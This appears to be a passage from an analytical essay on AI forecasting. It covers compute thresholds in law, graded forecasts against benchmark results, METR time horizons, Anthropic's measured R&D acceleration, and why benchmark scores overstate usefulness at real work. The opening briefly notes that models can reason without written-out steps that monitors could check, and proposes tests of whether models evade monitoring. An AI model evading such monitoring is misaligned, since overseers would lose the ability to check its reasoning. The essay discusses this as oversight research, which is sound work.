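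However, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another AI to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too.

Limits based on training compute look weaker still. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier AI, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run, because it could use the rest of its compute for experiments and synthetic data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

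Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. This combination seems better than any single limit, since each measure covers a gap in another. But a company would learn its capability score only after reinforcement learning, when the model already exists, and Lorica notes that companies held at a pretraining limit could use the wait to find better training methods.

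## How forecasts made from trends have fared since 2024

Many forecasts of what AI would do by a given date can now be compared with what happened, but nobody can yet check a forecast for a model with a hundred times GPT-4's training compute. The comparison shows how people go wrong when they extend a trend or ignore one, though it can't isolate the effect of size.

### The forecasts and the results

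Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd also scored his own forecasts from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

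An earlier survey, taken around the end of 2024, asked people to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in AI 2027, a scenario they helped write in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027.

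| Quantity and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | AI 2027 | 85% | 74.5% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
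| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours | On course in October 2026 |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that take experts hours or days. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, SWE-bench Verified on repairing real software, and LiveCodeBench Pro on problems from programming contests.

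The survey's forecasts for 2025 showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low. Besides the results in the table, the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security. The forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low, but they are not independent tests because a single year of fast progress would make all of them too low. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within his stated range. The other two forecasts were much too low.

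The survey's near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it relied heavily on people who answered after the top score had jumped. The best score was 2% when the survey began, and then OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement, a year early. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, which raised the overall median.

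### Mathematics, where few people used a trend

Specialists made the largest error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

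OpenAI's AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove a second, the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid. The researchers had expected the first solution to take about 30 years, and it came in under two.

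The survey's respondents probably arrived at 2054 by judging how far AI seemed from doing original mathematics, a mistake much like the one Erdil found in economists' forecasts. Extending a benchmark trend would be unlikely to give so late a date, since the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% in the month of the survey.

But extending the benchmark trend would not have been enough either. Todd used trends and still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He expected FrontierMath to saturate more slowly than it did, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding a new idea. The second judgement was reasonable in 2025, since no benchmark measured the ability to find new ideas, but it turned out to be wrong. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress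 in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

FrontierMath is one of the better examples of a benchmark whose trend understated what would follow. Scores could not rise above 100%, but AI went on to problems that no person had solved. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, however, because mathematics is also where developers gained most from reinforcement learning.

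### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed each result as a percentage of the pace the scenario predicted. In February 2026 the quantitative measures averaged about 65%, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. By July, new data had raised the average to about 75%.

Those averages combine very different results. In the scenario, SWE-bench Verified scores rose 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but actual scores rose 2.5 points. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in the model the forecasters meant to use, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. The overall figure is about 65% if each category of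 prediction counts equally and 75% if each prediction does, though the forecasters consider the second method worse.

The scenario overshot partly because it had AI tools noticeably speeding up AI research too early, by 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since lowered their estimate of how much those tools helped at the start of that year.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also thought 2025 might bring very fast progress. He considered it plausible that the 50% time horizon would reach 8 hours by August, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and got much larger training runs to work. GPT-5, which came out that month, reached just over 2 hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without any very large jumps, even though several companies had by then trained models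 much bigger than GPT-4. This is only modest evidence against the idea that scale brings sudden leaps because, as he points out, GPT-5 probably did not have a much better pretrained model underneath.

He then cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Evidence from the next few months did not support that change.

### Averaging a slow trend with a fast one

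Greenblatt reported that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He expected it to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate projects about 4.8 hours after six months. Claude Opus 4.6 was released at about that point, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a low end of 5.3 hours that was also above the projection.

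Todd says a main reason his own forecasts missed was that, in early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the slower earlier trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast follows the same pattern. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend gave a forecast of just under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the newer rate at one doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a 5-hour horizon would grow to about 50 hours in a year, which is above Cotra's upper figure of 40.

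Averaging two trends limits the worst possible error, but if the true rate is either the old one or the new one, the averaged forecast is unlikely to be right. A forecaster in that position would do better to state both outcomes, for example a 50% chance of about 17 hours and a 50% chance of about 50 hours, so that the range includes the result if the newer trend continues.

The February measurement did not settle which rate was right. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, by which time the old rate predicts a horizon of about 6.4 hours and the new rate 8.2 hours. Both lie within METR's range for Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on the tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside that suite, agents had written a working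 C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

There was good evidence by then that the trend had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several shapes of curve by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including the 50% time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single line fitted to both groups averages their trends.

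### Reading percentages on a straight line

Todd's second mistake was to treat equal numbers of percentage points as equal amounts of progress. Odds, the share of questions right divided by the share wrong, are a better guide:

| Change in score | Change in odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 to 0.042 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 to 0.250 | 2.3 |
| 10% to 12% | 0.111 to 0.136 | 1.2 |

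Measured in log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% in a year and forecasts another two points for the next year is therefore predicting that progress will slow sharply.

The reason lies in the S-curve behind Epoch AI's capability index. Rearranged, its formula is

score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

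where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α the test's slope. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by e^α, wherever the model stands on the curve. Steady growth in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor each year, while the percentage first crawls, then climbs quickly, then crawls again.

Forecasts for FrontierMath differ widely depending on whether the trend is extended in percentage points or in odds. The best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024, before o3, to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise for nine more months as a straight line in percentage points gives about 70% for September 2026. The odds of a correct answer grew 34-fold in the same year, and extending that growth rate gives 91%. The actual score was 94%. A line can be drawn through any two points, so the close match is partly luck, but the odds forecast does not depend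 much on the exact starting score. Starting from 3% would give 88%.

On a suitable scale, the FrontierMath score rose about as fast in 2026 as it had in 2025, so there was little acceleration for forecasters to miss.

Todd sometimes used the wrong scale, but his main problem with this benchmark was the wrong rate. He forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Between those forecasts the odds nearly triple each year, which produces an S-curve, but one that rises far too slowly.

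Measuring progress in odds instead of percentages does not correct every forecast. AI 2027 predicted much faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. The actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted gain in percentage points and about a sixth in odds. A straight line in percentages is too optimistic near the top of a test, but that does not explain this error, because the forecast was also too high in odds.

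At the floor, the method needs a starting score that means something. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar environments, rather like small video games, and leaves it to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, as the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports. The November results depend on how the test was set up:

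| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Launch | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

On the standard setup, the best score rose from almost nothing to 79% in eight months. Anyone who extended the flat line would have been badly wrong. Nobody could have calculated a growth rate in the odds from the launch results either, because "under 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.1%, and the odds differ ninefold between the two. Mowshowitz gives Astra's scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quoting ARC Prize, and Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

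The setup matters almost as much as the date. The same model scored 30 points higher with the adapted setup, a bigger gap than most of the errors in the 2025 survey. A forecast that doesn't specify the setup could therefore be right or wrong depending on which result someone picks.

### A change of slope at Anthropic

A forecaster who avoids all these mistakes can still be wrong if the trend changes. The best-documented recent case is Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR took no payment for the work.

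Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its internal capability index, have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR thinks the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

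The difference between these speed-ups is large in practice. Suppose capability had been growing by 13.6 points a year, the slope of Anthropic's line before Mythos Preview, and a forecaster extended this line to predict a score of 50% on some test a year ahead. If the test has a slope of 0.1, the score would instead be 53% with a speed-up of 1.1, 77% with 1.9, and 93% with 2.9.

Most readers can't check how METR chose within that range and have to rely on its judgement. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to withhold most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, so the redactions don't suggest that it was hiding its real view.

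Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at the public scores of released models could see a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change of slope. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. nostalgebraist suspects that the gains from reasoning training reached Anthropic late, and adds that nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

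METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it says other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. So even if the pace of progress has doubled, that is not evidence that larger models do better than the trend in smaller models predicts.

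Even people who study this question closely did not expect AI to speed up progress this much. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance for November. Events are now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure, although the scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred on most others.

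### Whether to extend the new slope

Forecasters now face the choice they faced in early 2025, between an old trend and a newer, faster one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to think that the new rate may not simply continue. The argument goes from overall progress back to the work of researchers:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. With equal contributions at the start, they must improve three times as fast.
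2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it may now amount to about ten times the labour.

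Anthropic's staff report being about twelve times as productive, which fits, though people can misjudge their own productivity. If AI's help grows faster than good ideas become harder to find, progress will accelerate again, and forecasts that extend the new slope will be too low. If it grows more slowly, progress will slow and those forecasts will be too high.

Lifland and colleagues all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds of that happening before 2029. One of their simpler methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and still reaches that point by the end of 2027. That forecast is based on about a year of data from one company. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up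 was a late gain from reasoning training, the faster pace might last, as OpenAI's did, but there would be much less reason to expect another speed-up.

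## Where benchmark scores run ahead of real work

Forecasts that AI will soon replace the researchers who build it depend on benchmark gains carrying over to everyday research. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their models handle internal company work. The models did much worse than their benchmark scores suggested.

### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

In Naam's comparison, benchmark time horizons at 80% reliability were 33 times as long as internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting each model's ECI into the time horizon METR would measure. The internal horizons come from the companies' own data. OpenAI's data is in *Research acceleration* (2026), its November report on how coding agents are changing its research. Google's is in the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon, updated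 on 13 October according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

Naam also estimated that the best AI available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the smaller ratios of 33 and 41 were calculated from the same internal figures, the companies' own models had benchmark horizons of 6 to 7 hours.

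The smaller ratios are fairer because the larger ones also include the best model's lead over the models that OpenAI and Google were using.

The gap looks smaller at lower reliability. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon is about two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon.

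Success also depended heavily on the type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models. If a company's tasks at every length were split equally between these two types, its agents would succeed 52% of the time regardless of length. They would have no 80% horizon, even though they would clearly be useful for some jobs.

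### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the statistical method of combining benchmarks, and they describe even the best benchmarks as narrow glimpses of what AI can do. Converting an ECI score into hours assumes that models with equal scores can handle tasks of equal length, but a single average hides how uneven a model's abilities are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure this unevenness, since models can match experts on hard tasks and fail at some that most people find simple.

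The human times add more uncertainty. METR's testers are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. If OpenAI's task lengths are for its own staff, an hour of work there might count as several hours in METR's suite. If that accounts for a factor of four, and METR's horizons are also 2.3 times too long, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered, the ratio of 33 would shrink to 3.6. But ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts makes METR's horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would widen the gap. Measurement problems could explain most of the gap only if several large ones all inflated it.

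Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. If so, the best AI could do much better at real work than the ratios of 33 and 41 suggest, although the ratios themselves would not change. Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, even in METR's redacted report, so nobody outside the company can make the same comparison for its models.

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that a large speed-up at one company would be visible at the other. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents rose by about 900% from July to November, and lines of code per person also rose steeply, but experiments per researcher barely increased. This is some evidence against a large speed-up at OpenAI, though a shortage of computing power could also limit the number of experiments, and researchers may be choosing better ones.

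The last objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask for a result that the data can't provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Even a few such tasks can sharply reduce an 80% horizon. In this invented example, the agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on tasks it could in principle do:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
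|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short ones. METR removes or rewrites confusing tasks, so its suite should contain fewer of them. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap at 80% reliability, but much less of the gap at 50%.

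The gap still matters to an employer. Impossible requests are part of ordinary work, and a good employee notices the problem and asks about it. An agent that returns a confident wrong answer is less useful, even if nobody could have completed the task as written.

### METR's November update

METR released new results two days after OpenAI's report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Their new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one.

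Longer tasks let METR test stronger models, but they are hard to calibrate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the previous suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Paying people to spend weeks on a task is even less practical, so the longest horizons probably depend heavily on estimates too.

The models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of these, both relevant to AI research:

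- Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff did not consider any of them useful.
- Models scored the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have improved at designing tests. A year ago METR rated models' work "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These labels rank the models but don't measure how far apart they are, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate to compare with the tenfold rise on checkable tasks. METR researcher Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

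METR had been similarly careful about Claude Mythos 5.2. In a summary of its pre-release tests, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a strong result in training a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain.

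### Why scores and usefulness come apart

Benchmark designers need to score thousands of attempts cheaply, so they favour tasks that a computer can score. METR says its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people, earlier conversations and goals that no program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

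*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. They objected to poor code quality and to changes that broke the project's conventions. At that rejection rate, a model that scores 80% on the benchmark would produce acceptable repairs only 40% of the time. Maintainers reject some human work too, so the rate for AI code should be compared with the rate for human-written code that passes the same tests.

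Models can do better than their time horizons suggest when a task is extremely well specified. Cotra says this of certain software tasks, and notes that the tasks in METR's suite are not specified that precisely. The size of the gap therefore depends on how fully someone can specify the task, and most people don't give their colleagues complete specifications.

Training also widens the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Reinforcement learning needs a result to reward, which is easy to get in programming and mathematics because a computer can run the code or check the answer. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers therefore improve models most on the kinds of task that are also most common in benchmarks, even if they never train on test-like questions.

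A score that matches people's can also be misleading if the answer key is unreliable. Suppose a test asks whether one sentence follows from another, and careful people score 90% because they disagree with the official answer on 10 of the 100 questions, where the wording is ambiguous. A model that has learned the habits of the key's writer might also score 90% by matching the key on all the ambiguous questions and missing 10 clear ones that a careful person would get right.

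Benchmark scores can also understate how well a model does real work. Test designers often choose unusually hard or ambiguous questions, so a model that gets 90% of them right may do much better on ordinary requests.

Many benchmarks also test only the part of a job that is easiest to isolate. A newspaper could check whether readers can tell an AI's articles from a reporter's, but a reporter also has to decide what is news, persuade people to talk, judge whom to believe and answer for mistakes.

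### Tests on people's own work

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Later that year, it ran a more direct test in which experienced developers worked on software projects they already knew, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

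One model from those months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a 50% horizon of an hour on METR's later suite. So a model could do half of the hour-long tasks on a benchmark while such models were slowing experts down. This is probably partly because the experts knew their own code, whereas METR bases its horizons on people who start with little or no context. The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

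In a more recent test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which have the highest ECIs. The result fits Naam's view that high scores don't yet mean dependable work. It also weakens the objection that Anthropic's models might be an exception, because Fable 5.2 is one of Anthropic's best. But the tasks came from one organisation, and a model that falls short of an employee can still produce a useful first draft.

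### A constant lag or a widening gap

Forecasts of growth can still be right even if the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. If the benchmark and real-work horizons both double every 3.6 months, the ratio between them stays the same. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so OpenAI's internal horizon would be about 18 months behind its benchmark horizon, and Google's would be about 19 months behind. Forecasters could extend the benchmark trend and add a year and a half to their dates.

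If the internal horizon grows more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. This table starts from OpenAI's approximate figures and compares a constant lag with an internal horizon that doubles only every seven months:

| Time from start | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon, constant lag | Internal horizon, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 year | 67 hours | 2 hours | 39 minutes |
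| 2 years | 670 hours | 20 hours | 2.2 hours |

In the last column, the ratio grows from 33 to about 100 after one year and 310 after two. The internal horizon still grows more than tenfold, so AI systems could improve rapidly at real work even if the gap widened.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which supports a constant lag instead. METR expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 33 is within its expected range. However, much of the evidence from other fields also comes from benchmarks, so growth in ordinary work could still be slower.

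Four months is too short to settle this. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.2-fold in that time, and one that doubles every seven months grows 1.5-fold. The gap between them is about 45%, so measurements that drift by more than that can't tell them apart. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because the tasks changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

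The mix of tasks inside a company can change too. Employees who see an agent succeed will probably give it harder work of the same length, which would make its horizon seem to grow more slowly than it does. The benchmark trend may also understate the growth in AI's horizons. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

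The current evidence is therefore much stronger for a large gap between benchmark scores and real work than for a widening one. A company could test whether the gap is widening by running each new model on the same sample of past jobs and having staff grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If time horizons on those jobs grew as fast as the ones METR reports, the lag between benchmarks and real work would be roughly constant.

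The gap between benchmark scores and real work will probably widen somewhat while developers train mainly on checkable tasks. But METR's ratings for test design improved noticeably in a year, so progress on judgement has not stopped.

### Too high for today, too low for tomorrow

Benchmarks can overstate how useful today's AI is and still lead people to underestimate a later system, because usefulness depends on how much checking the work needs as well as how often the AI succeeds.

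Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking the AI's attempt takes 40. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. With a success rate of p, the AI saves an average of 60p − 40 minutes. People could also skip the check, but then suppose each mistake costs 10 hours to put right. The average saving becomes 60 − 600(1 − p) minutes:

| AI's success rate | Minutes saved with checking | Minutes saved without checking |
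|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −240 |
| 80% | 8 | −60 |
| 90% | 14 | 0 |
| 95% | 17 | 30 |
| 99% | 19 | 54 |

With a 50% success rate, the AI would have a 50% horizon of an hour on a benchmark, but it wastes people's time however they use it. The developers in METR's trial may have lost time in a similar way. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% increases the most time people can save from nothing to 8 minutes. Raising it from 90% to 99% increases that saving from 14 minutes to 54, because people can stop checking the AI's work. Judging later gains by the first improvement would therefore greatly underestimate their value.

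This supports the claim that benchmark scores can stay on trend while AI's practical effects grow much faster, but only for work where AI becomes reliable enough to use without checking. If each mistake wasted 100 hours, skipping the check would save no time even if the AI were right 99% of the time.

Companies can also close part of the gap without a better model, by letting an agent read a team's messages, documents and past decisions. This gives the agent some of the context that METR's tasks leave out, so it may do better at real work while its benchmark score stays the same. Usefulness could then grow faster than benchmark scores for a while, even though it started far behind.
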